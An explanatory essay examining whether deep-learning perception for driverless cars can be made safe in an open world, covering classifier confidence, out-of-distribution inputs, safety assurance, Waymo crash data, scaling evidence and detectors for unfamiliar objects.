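# Making deep-learning perception safe in an open world: the case for a different approach and the rival proposals

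## What does it mean for perception to be safe in an open world?

Driverless cars, delivery drones and many robots steer using data from cameras, radars and lidars (laser range-finders). Perception is the part of the system that turns this data into a description of the surroundings. Engineers now mostly build it from deep neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers that developers tune on examples instead of writing rules. They have little choice. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that nobody can specify every way a pedestrian might look, so no rule-based program could recognise every pedestrian.

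A public road is an open world, meaning an environment whose objects and situations nobody can list in advance. Loads fall off trucks, animals wander out, and manufacturers release vehicles that did not exist when developers collected their images. Researchers disagree about whether deep-learning perception can be safe in such an environment, and they do not always mean the same thing by "safe". *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) argues that the known weaknesses of deep neural networks call for "a fundamentally different approach". *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) had already concluded that no adjustment to the networks would reduce their failures to a level safety-critical systems can tolerate. Yet robotaxis that rely on deep learning carry passengers every day, and the largest fleet crashes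 less often than human drivers do.

### From camera image to action

The front camera of a car on a city street captures a frame showing a woman cycling near the kerb ahead. In the typical pipeline that Jha and colleagues describe, the frame goes at the same time to a localizer, which works out where the car is, and to an object detector, which draws a box around each region that contains something of interest. A classifier then assigns the contents of each box to one of a fixed list of classes, here "cyclist". Often a single network both detects and classifies objects. Next, a tracker links the woman's box to the boxes from earlier frames, estimates her speed and extrapolates her path. Finally, a fusion program places her, the car and the readings from the other sensors in one set of coordinates.

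Perception produces the world model, the system's internal description of the objects around it and how they will move. The model lists each object's position, size, velocity, type and likely intent, along with the lanes, the signs and a grid that marks which patches of road are occupied. The action software plans from this model, which is its only information about the street.

An error in the classifier therefore affects steering and braking. The class matters because it helps predict how an object will move. Bicycles mostly travel with traffic, while pedestrians mostly cross it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. If the label is wrong, such a system performs the wrong manoeuvre even when the bounding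 box is correctly placed.

### How a classifier learns, and why it always picks something

Developers start with a large collection of images that people have labelled. For each image, the network produces a probability for every class, and the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If that probability is 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 10%, the loss is about 2.3. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts all the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The network learns correlations between pixels and labels, as Willers and colleagues stress, and not what a cyclist is.

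The last step inside most classifiers is a formula called softmax. The network computes one raw score for each class, and these scores can be any numbers at all. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

The outputs are always positive and always add up to 100%. Nothing is left over for "none of these".

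Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize three classes, and a deer steps onto the road. Its long body on thin legs shares some visual features with a bicycle. The scores below are invented, but a real system would do the same arithmetic.

| Class | Raw score | e^(score) | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| Cyclist | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
| Car | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |

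The world model now records the deer as a cyclist, with 94% confidence, so the tracker predicts that it will continue along the lane, as a cyclist would, when it may well bolt across.

Softmax also discards information. Subtracting 4 from every score in the table, which makes them −3, 1 and −2, leaves the percentages exactly the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If low scores for every class were a sign that the object matched none of them well, softmax would remove that sign before the rest of the system received the answer.

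*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to a "closed world" assumption: the percentages make sense only if every object belongs to one of the listed classes. Confidence also doesn't reliably fall as inputs get stranger. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that networks of a common type can produce arbitrarily high confidence on data far from the training set.

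A related weakness is poor calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) warned roboticists in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* that raw softmax outputs are not calibrated. Developers can correct them afterwards, but the correction holds for the kind of data they used to make it, so a classifier calibrated for pedestrians, cyclists and cars may still be badly miscalibrated for deer.

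### Four kinds of input

Most of what a camera records on an ordinary day is typical. An adult walks over a crosswalk in daylight, in a pose and in clothes that the training set contains thousands of times. Networks do well here, though not perfectly. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, still got about 9% of the test pictures wrong, and those pictures were of the same sort as the ones it had trained on. (A car gets many looks at each object, so an error rate on single pictures does not translate directly into missed pedestrians.)

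Atypical members of known classes are harder. Salay and Czarnecki imagine a person walking a bicycle, to whom a classifier gives 55% for cyclist, 40% for pedestrian and 5% for car. The top answer is wrong, since someone on foot is a pedestrian, but the close scores at least signal to the rest of the system that something is odd. Other examples are an overturned truck and, for a detector trained in summer, people in winter coats. Salay and Czarnecki believe that training will never cover all such cases, because whether someone is a cyclist depends on what they are doing, not how they look.

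A novel object belongs to none of the classes on the list, so even a more careful look cannot produce a correct label. The deer is one example. Ferreira and colleagues mention another, a dog crossing the road in view of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes that has no class for dogs. In such cases, the most the system can do is register that the object is unknown and act accordingly. A separate field of research studies how well networks can do even that.

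Familiar objects can also appear in unfamiliar conditions, such as a pedestrian in thick fog when all the training images were clear. Snow, darkness and a failing camera have similar effects. A right answer exists in these cases, and the system may recover it by cleaning up the image or switching to another sensor. Neither remedy helps with the overturned truck, because it is already clearly visible.

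The borders between these categories are not sharp. Electric scooters arrived after developers had assembled many of their data sets, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network that was not trained on them to classify the rider as a pedestrian. The rider could count as an unusual pedestrian or a novel object, depending on how the developers defined their list of classes. For safety, it matters more that the rider moves several times faster than the tracker would normally allow for a pedestrian.

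Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data. The deer and the pedestrian in the fog are both OOD. The person with the bicycle may or may not be, since the training set could easily include a few similar images. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some OOD inputs are harmless and that networks also make dangerous errors on ordinary inputs.

### Assurance, and the conditions it applies to

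Developers can limit what a system must handle by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. A robotaxi company may exclude snow, freeways, or every city but one. This helps considerably with unfamiliar conditions, because people can name weather and road types in advance, but much less with novel objects, which turn up on permitted roads in permitted weather. The car must also recognise when it is leaving its domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast, and notes that human drivers used to make this judgement.

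*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) takes assurance to mean justified confidence that a system has the properties it needs. For perception, that means justified confidence that harmful failures stay below a stated rate within the ODD. A car might be safe but lack assurance because nobody can show that it is safe. Developers try to justify this confidence with a safety case, a structured argument that draws on tests, simulations and road data.

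Two industry standards shape these arguments. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A network that labels a deer as a cyclist has not malfunctioned in this sense, because its code ran as written. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by a system that has no faults but is not good enough for the situation.

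Both standards aim to assure what the vehicle does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise argues that, although the newest and largest networks have greatly improved perception, assurance concerns the behaviour of the whole system rather than the accuracy of one part. Accuracy scores can overstate or understate safety. A car travelling at 30 km/h does no harm by failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, but Willers and colleagues observe that the usual metrics count this miss the same as one directly in front of the car.

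### Two meanings of "safe enough"

By one definition, a system is safe enough if it crashes less often, on average, than human drivers would over the same miles. The German car industry calls this a positive risk balance, and the robotaxi company Waymo does well by this measure. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published a comparison of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same four cities and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, but that the advantage in overall crashes was only 35% in San Francisco and absent in Austin, where the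 sample was small.

In the other meaning, perception is safe if the developer can justify a bound on the risk from each hazard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the car failing to detect a road worker in yellow clothing. The developer lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and shows that none exceeds an acceptable level. Koopman and Widen describe this as the car industry's normal practice. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, takes a similar approach. It pursues specific defects and patterns of crashes, and has not historically asked whether a vehicle is safer on balance. The bound need not be zero. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) warns that rules written around absolute safety could keep automated vehicles off the road altogether.

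A system can pass the first test and fail the second because, in an average, gains in one place can offset losses in another. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the extreme case of a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. To use invented numbers, if human drivers would have caused 100 deaths, 2 of them among these children, and the fleet causes 50, all among these children, then total deaths fall by half but the risk to the children is 25 times as high.

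Rare hazards may not show up in the average. If a fleet meets an object at random, once per 50 million miles on average, and always misreads it, the chance of never meeting it in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study is e^(−1), or about 37%. If the fleet never met it, the crash record would look the same as it would without the flaw. One such flaw may not matter much, but Koopman and Widen worry about a heavy tail, a very large number of very rare hazards that together make up a real share of the risk. The average also describes only past driving. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, one bad update or a citywide power cut could cause many crashes at once, which the separate mistakes of human drivers rarely do.

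The two meanings of safety can differ in practice. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had an excellent average record while one hazard was still not under control. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own figures of 0.58 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 1.98 for human drivers. Yet in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service there and in other cities to fix how the cars operated around construction sites, although no Waymo car in Phoenix had been in a crash connected with freeway construction.

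Waymo's safety staff call this a false choice in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. Some are averages, such as predicted collisions per million miles against a human benchmark. Others concern particular dangers, and the engineers set a risk target for each hazard cause they have identified. For severe scenarios that nobody has identified yet, the criterion is a qualitative judgement based on evidence such as how often new ones still turn up. This seems a reasonable way to run a company, but it leaves the open-world part of the problem to judgement. Waymo (2025) also acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

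### Incremental fixes and different approaches

An incremental fix keeps the network in its role and improves it or adds safeguards around it. Developers might collect pictures of deer and retrain the network, add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, or ship a software update that slows the car near traffic cones. A different approach changes how perception is built, or how much the rest of the system relies on it. The car might check the network's quick answer with slower reasoning, predict what each sensor should report and treat a mismatch as a warning, or let a simple separate program brake regardless of the network's answer. Some designs are hard to classify. A detector that only raises an alarm is an incremental fix, but if the alarm switches the car to another way of interpreting the scene, that begins to look like a redesign. A different approach can still use neural networks,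 as Salay and Czarnecki do for the fast half of their design.

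## Why might no amount of training make a classifier good enough?

Collecting more pictures and retraining makes sense only if the remaining errors eventually become rare enough or harmless enough. Salay and Czarnecki doubt that they will because of what words like "cyclist" mean, and Jha and colleagues doubt it because of what a network does with pixels. Both arguments are at least four years old, and researchers have since measured several things that both groups had to assume.

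### The argument from concepts

Salay and Czarnecki concede that a neural network is a universal approximator, meaning that with enough adjustable numbers it can reproduce practically any relation between inputs and outputs. But they argue that even with this capacity, enough examples won't necessarily push the error as low as anyone likes.

1. Concepts, more than looks, determine who belongs to the classes a car needs. A cyclist has one or more wheels, carries a rider and moves by the rider's effort.
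2. Checking whether an object has such features can take any amount of reasoning.
3. A classifier that learns only from images of objects learns visual features, such as the shapes and textures that usually accompany a label.
4. Visual features stand in well for the concept only where members of the class happen to look alike. People on ordinary bicycles resemble one another, and so do people on recumbent cycles, but the two groups look different.
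5. It is therefore always possible to find a cyclist whom the classifier misses because of unusual looks, or a non-cyclist whom it accepts because of familiar ones.
6. So a network that learns from object images alone "cannot ever achieve perfect accuracy", however many images its developers supply.

Salay and Czarnecki raise the obvious objection themselves and call it an apparent paradox. A car has no direct access to concepts. It has to use its sensors to detect whether a thing has wheels or whether its rider is pedalling. Every conceptual feature therefore comes down to visual features (or other sensor readings), so visual features must be enough after all.

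The argument is that a classifier would need to learn too many visual features. If a bicycle has flowers tied all over its frame, the flowers distort its appearance, and a cyclist classifier may get it wrong. A separate reasoning process could run a flower classifier on the odd patches, identify them as flowers, and conclude that flowers don't affect whether someone is cycling. To manage this alone, the cyclist classifier would have to learn what flowers look like, along with everything else that might ever appear on or around a bicycle, which includes most of the things in the world.

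### How much of "never" survives

With this answer the argument holds, but its conclusion is weaker. If a person can tell from a photograph that the flowery object is a bicycle with a rider, the photograph contains the necessary information and, as conceded at the start, some network could extract it. The obstacle is the number of examples, which Salay and Czarnecki describe as a problem of scalability.

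The problem is worse if networks can't recombine what they have learned. Suppose developers want a classifier to cope with 1,000 kinds of object that people might attach to a bicycle. There are 1,000 ways to attach one kind, 499,500 ways to attach two and about 166 million ways to attach three. A network that had to see every combination could never finish training. A network that learned flowers from pictures of gardens and bicycles from pictures of streets, and could put the two together, might need examples of only the 1,000 kinds. There is some evidence that networks do this. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that driving networks with enough training data show "combinatorial generalization", the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. How far that ability extends has to be tested and can't be deduced from the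 argument from concepts.

The claim about definitions is also weaker than it seems, partly because of research that Salay and Czarnecki review in the same paper. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for conditions that all games share and could not find them. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that categories are graded, with some members more typical than others. Psychologists now think that people judge membership partly by similarity to a typical case or to remembered examples, which is somewhat like what a classifier does. So some objects have no correct label. For example, it is unclear whether someone coasting downhill on a scooter with a seat is a cyclist. Perfect accuracy has no clear meaning in such cases, and the car doesn't need a label as long as it can estimate how fast and in which direction the rider might move.

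Finally, the conclusion covers only networks that learn from pictures of objects. A single frame hardly shows that a rider's effort is moving the vehicle, but a second of video shows the rider's legs going round. Sünderhauf and colleagues complained in 2018 that robot vision rarely used the continuous stream of related images a robot receives, or the robot's ability to move its viewpoint. A system that uses video, radar and lidar has evidence about wheels, riders and motion that a photograph lacks. The argument doesn't strictly apply to such a system, though it may still meet objects it can't identify with any of its sensors.

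### Fitting curves to pixels

Jha and colleagues argue, without relying on any theory of concepts, that deep learning is essentially very sophisticated curve fitting, a view they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A student does the same thing in two dimensions by plotting a dozen measurements, drawing a smooth line through them and reading off a value in between. A network does it with many thousands of pixel values. The result is reliable only if the world also varies smoothly between the measurements, and Jha and colleagues point out that failures of safety-critical systems often come from unanticipated cases that differ abruptly from their neighbours. They add that a classifier has to work backwards from an image to the scene that caused it, and many different scenes can produce the same image.

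Their main evidence is adversarial examples, images altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, to change the classifier's answer. A common way to make one is to keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the loss. Researchers have also found masks that fool a given classifier when laid over any image, and small stickers that make networks misread real traffic signs. Defences have a poor record. Jha and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who easily bypassed ten methods of detecting such images.

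They think adversarial examples prove that classifications are fragile, because for every image the network gets right, there may be several that differ by only a few pixels and that it gets wrong. This fragility worries them more than sabotage does.

Attackers can find small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, but this is little evidence of how often a car will meet such changes by accident. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if each can move one step up or down, there are 2^150,528 altered versions. An attacker searches for the worst of these and can find harmful ones even if they are a tiny fraction of the total, while dirt on a lens or a change in the light might practically never produce one. The existence of harmful versions does show that networks draw the boundaries between classes in places where people would not, and that ordinary accuracy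 scores fail to reveal this. On the related subject of assurance, Salay and Czarnecki argue that a machine can match the average human score and still make errors that no human would, so developers should also check that cases easy for people are easy for the machine.

Progress against deliberate attacks has been slow and resource-intensive. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers hardened against such attacks, mostly by including adversarial examples in the training data. The table gives the most robust network on each of three standard picture collections as of July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The attacker may change each colour value by a few steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

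| Collection | Largest change allowed | Most robust network, unaltered images | Same network under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

No hardened network in the ranking is as accurate on unaltered images as the best ordinary one. This tradeoff is unattractive for a car, which would lose accuracy on every trip to resist an attack that may never come. Bunzel notes that the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so the scores may understate what developers could achieve today.

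Larger and more natural alterations matter more on the road, and the evidence on these is more encouraging for the incremental camp. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision networks on images with shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, naturalistic corruption and changes of artistic style. They measured the share of images that each network had classified correctly but got wrong after the change. On average, that share fell by 13.4 percentage points with every tenfold increase in network size, but by only 3.2 points with every tenfold increase in training images. At the second rate, a ten-point improvement would take roughly 1,500 times as much data. Bigger networks usually train on more images, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the contribution of data shrank to about half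 a point.

The choice of training images mattered more than their number. The most robust network, Meta's DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of the altered images. Two networks with about 155 times as much training data did almost as well.

One experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues illustrates the critics' worry. They retrained an older network on images partly covered by geometric patterns. Afterwards it coped with patterns of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not new colours, so it had apparently not learned the general idea that something was in front of the object. Six human volunteers with no such training stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength of pattern. At the greatest strength, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right. However, the volunteers had only ten easy classes to choose from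 and no time limit, so the test doesn't show how well people would do in the time a driver has.

### Is imperfect the same as unsafe?

Neither paper shows by argument alone that a classifier that can never be perfect can never be safe enough. Salay and Czarnecki's standard is an unimpaired adult driver, whose perception is also imperfect. They even suggest that developers concentrate training on the kinds of image where a mistake would be dangerous, which is an incremental approach.

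Jha and colleagues' stronger conclusion is that no adjustment can make failures rare enough. This depends on the failure rate, but they do not estimate that rate or say what level would be tolerable, and they describe their paper as purely conceptual. They may well be right, but the conclusion does not follow from the premise that networks fit curves, because a fitted curve can be extremely accurate where data are plentiful.

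A better argument that imperfect classifiers are dangerous is that their errors can persist from frame to frame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses a cyclist in one frame out of 100 and that the misses are independent. The chance that it misses her in ten consecutive frames is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. Another classifier, also 99% accurate on single frames, might recognise 99 cyclists out of 100 in every frame and miss the hundredth in every frame because of how she looks. Its chance of missing a cyclist in all ten frames is still one in 100, so only this second classifier is likely to cause a collision.

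The gap between looks and concepts produces persistent errors. The flowery bicycle is still covered in flowers in the next frame, so the network is likely to misclassify it again. When such an error covers a whole region of inputs, such as all red cars, it is a systemic fault. More frames from the same camera do not correct a systemic fault, and adding more networks may not either. Jha and colleagues say there is no reason to assume that the networks in an ensemble, which pool their answers, fail independently. Voting can therefore raise accuracy without providing assurance. Jha and colleagues are more hopeful about different kinds of sensors. A lidar should register the flowery bicycle as a solid object at a certain distance, however a camera network classifies it, and that may be enough for braking.

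### Can a network learn the concept?

Many vision networks now learn from pictures and text together. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on web images and their captions. Training moves the representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a new image, the program compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a cyclist" and "a photo of a pedestrian" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the network was given no examples prepared for the task. Newer vision-language models connect an image network to a large language model and can answer questions about a picture.

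In principle, this directly addresses the argument from concepts, because text contains much that pictures do not show, such as the fact that bicycles need pedalling and that flowers are decoration. It is less clear whether the networks use this knowledge when they process an image.

One difficulty is that people who write captions leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that the word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a very large public dataset, but only about 0.2% of the data involves temporal relations such as "before a game". Temporal relations are also harder to transfer from one example to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but the moments before a game look nothing like the moments before an exam. "Propelled by the rider's effort" seems like something a caption would omit.

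Another piece of evidence comes from bird identification. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which two CLIP-style networks matched photographs to species. Both did best when the text was just the name of the species. When researchers added conceptual information to the name, and then a description in the style of a field guide, accuracy fell. A person who understood the description would have found it helpful. The networks seem to have tied names to appearances without being able to apply a definition. (They were built for short texts, which may explain part of the drop.)

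Language models offer a more encouraging example. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between stars and their constellations. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text, yet with five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time. A test of whether the model stored the relation in a simple, linear form succeeded only 44% of the time, and the result depended strongly on how often the pairs occurred in training. A model can evidently get rare facts right without storing them in a form that would make its answers easy to inspect.

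The most direct evidence on vision-language models suggests that the limit lies in reasoning about a scene more than in naming what is there. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, gave multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images to 26 models, whose language parts had between 1 billion and 72 billion adjustable numbers. They then fitted the error rates to this formula:

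error = floor + A/N^α + B/R^β

Here N is the size of the language part and R is the number of image pieces, or tokens, the model receives. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The last two terms shrink as N and R grow, and the floor is the error that would remain if both grew without limit.

The floor was close to zero for identifying objects in most types of scene, but 78% for reasoning about aerial and satellite images. Zhao and colleagues also followed individual questions through each series of models. In 31% of these cases, accuracy averaged below 20% across all the sizes tested, and larger models and more image detail hardly helped. Such cases were more common among reasoning questions (42%) than among perception questions (27%).

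The incremental camp can fairly cite the result on object identification, because classifiers name objects. But the smallest error floor the fitting procedure allowed was 0.001, so the fit cannot distinguish a model that would err once in 1,000 questions from one that would err once in a billion. A category can also have a near-zero floor even if models never get some of its questions right. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and some of the floors may be different for later models.

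Even a model that reasons well may fail to act on its reasoning, as *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) concludes. The paper presents a collection of 1,000 short driving scenes, with an emphasis on bad weather, road closures and other rare events.

### What more data does for rare things

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported evidence against the incremental approach in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of CLIP models and image generators, then checked how well the models handled each concept. Each time the number of examples grew by a fixed factor, performance rose by the same amount. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take 10,000 pictures, and the ten after that take 100,000. The pattern held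 even after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. Udandarao and colleagues turned 290 of the rarest, among them the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, into a test called "Let It Wag!". The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was narrower for larger models. These results would come close to proving that rare objects stay out of reach if developers could get ten times as many pictures of kingbirds only by collecting ten times as many pictures of everything else.

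Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, later improved accuracy by changing how often the network trained on each part of the image collection, without changing the collection itself. They sorted the images into about 50,000 groups by content. Some groups held more than a million images and others fewer than 1,000. They drew from each group in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2, so a group 1,000 times as large as another supplied only about four times as many images. With the same total number of images processed, accuracy on "Let It Wag!" rose from 36.2% to 46.5%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.2% to 69.2%.

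So the need for exponentially more data applies mainly when data is collected indiscriminately. Resampling improved the network, but it still got more than half of the rare concepts wrong, and no sampling scheme can repeat a picture that isn't in the collection.

Combining a larger network with more training images can also improve accuracy a great deal. In the bird test, OpenAI's CLIP network identified 57.2% of the photographs from the name of the species alone, while a newer network of the same general type identified 88.8%. According to the list of models in Zimmerli and colleagues, the newer type has a little over twice as many adjustable numbers and learned from 5 billion images instead of 400 million. This is not a controlled comparison, because the training images were also selected differently. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that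 general-purpose models still struggle with very fine categories and do not outperform networks designed for them. That matters less for a car, which seldom needs such fine distinctions.

### What more data does for driving

Some of the best evidence for scaling in driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of human driving to train networks that predict how road users will move and plan the car's path. They then tested the networks in a closed-loop simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made far more or far less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as a power law of training computation, so each tenfold increase removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures that training could remove. The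 fitted curve also includes a constant that more computation does not reduce.

This is impressive, but it tests prediction and planning, not perception. The networks received positions, speeds and bounding boxes from a separate perception system. If that system had misclassified a deer as a cyclist, the networks would have received it as a cyclist. Baniodeh and colleagues found a similar constant in the networks' prediction error, and suspect that the limited information from perception contributes to it.

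Tests of networks that go directly from camera images to driving do include perception. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained such a system on amounts of data ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours and measured, among other things, the average distance between failures in simulation. According to the summary in *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), the gains were roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the data gave about the same improvement. An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that larger data sets brought the planned paths steadily closer to those of human drivers, but that driving in the closed-loop test did not keep improving indefinitely.

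Choosing the data helps, as it does with pictures from the web. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. Developers can now also generate rare scenarios. *M4World* (2026) gives the example of a truck hauling trees, which appeared in fewer than five clips among hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. Its developers adapted a video generator to those clips, used it to produce synthetic ones, and trained an object detector on the synthetic clips. The detector then found substantially more of these trucks and remained about as accurate on ordinary objects. *OpenLongTail* (2026) takes the same approach to work zones, unusual vehicles and other uncommon events.

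This is probably the incremental camp's best answer to the argument from concepts. An object that is rare on the road can still be common in training, and a handful of examples may be enough to start from. But the procedure depends on somebody knowing that the truck is a problem, so it doesn't help with objects that nobody has thought of yet. According to *M4World*, developers usually define such cases one by one, each with its own failure to correct.

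### What the argument leaves to evidence

The argument from concepts gives good reason to expect that a classifier relying on appearance will consistently misread some kinds of object, and that developers cannot rule this out by citing the number of images they used. The curve-fitting argument adds that success on a test set is weak evidence about inputs that lie off the fitted curve. Neither argument shows that the remaining errors must be frequent or harmful. The trend since 2022 favours the incremental camp on both frequency and harm, though more because of larger networks and better-chosen data than because of more data.

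The experiments count errors per hundred pictures, or at best per thousand, while a bound on a serious hazard might be one harmful mistake in many millions of miles. To convert one rate into the other, a developer would need to know how often cars meet each kind of misclassified object, how long the error lasts, and whether another sensor catches it. The experiments don't provide this information, and test driving provides some of it only slowly. Jha and colleagues cite estimates, including one from the RAND Corporation, that it would take between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of test miles to demonstrate acceptable safety. The bound would be easier to meet if the car could detect unfamiliar objects, because it could then slow down for the tree-hauling truck without knowing what it was.

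## Can a classifier tell that it has never seen something?

The most common way to deal with unfamiliar objects is to leave the classifier as it is and add an OOD detector. The detector computes a score for each object and compares it with a threshold the developers chose. If the score crosses the threshold, the world model records "unknown" instead of "cyclist", and the car can slow down or keep its distance.

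Open-set recognition means naming familiar objects correctly and rejecting objects from unknown classes. OOD detection is broader because it covers any change in the data (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*). That includes familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in a raincoat (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*). A detector that flags the dog is correct under the broad definition, but the system then rejects an object that it might have recognised.

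An object can be unfamiliar to the network even if the developers planned for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that is inside the ODD but appears in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the training data do cover, if the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

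### Open space risk

Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem a formula in 2013. Treat each object as a point whose coordinates are its measured features. The training examples occupy some parts of this space, and everything far from any of them is open space. For a classifier that recognises a single class, let f(x) be 1 wherever it answers "cyclist" and 0 elsewhere. Then:

open space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

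O is the open space, and S is a large region containing both O and the training examples. The risk is the share of the space labelled "cyclist" that lies far from any known cyclist.

Suppose a classifier uses two features, each running from 0 to 100, and all the training cyclists fall inside a square 10 units wide. A classifier that separates cyclists from pedestrians with a straight line down the middle assigns 5,000 square units to cyclists. Of these, 4,900 are open space, so the risk is 98%. A classifier that draws a 12-by-12 square around the examples has a risk of 31% (44 square units out of 144). Softmax classifiers behave more like the straight-line classifier, since they divide the entire space among the known classes.

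A classifier could reduce open space risk to zero by drawing its boundary so tightly that it rejected most real cyclists, so Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimising that risk and ordinary errors together. The formula for open space risk measures volume, not how often objects occur at each point, so a low value can't be converted into a rate of missed deer.

### Confidence, distance and reconstruction

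The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence. They flag an object if its highest softmax probability is below, say, 90%. Such a detector would accept a deer that the classifier labels a cyclist with 93.6% confidence. Other versions use the raw scores. If the deer's highest raw score is 5 and real cyclists usually get 12, a threshold on the raw score catches the deer. The energy score uses the raw scores of all the classes:

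energy score = ln(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The deer's raw scores of 1, 5 and 2 give an energy score of 5.1. Lowering all three by 4 reduces the energy score to 1.1 but leaves the softmax output unchanged. Even so, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the plain softmax threshold remains competitive with more elaborate methods.

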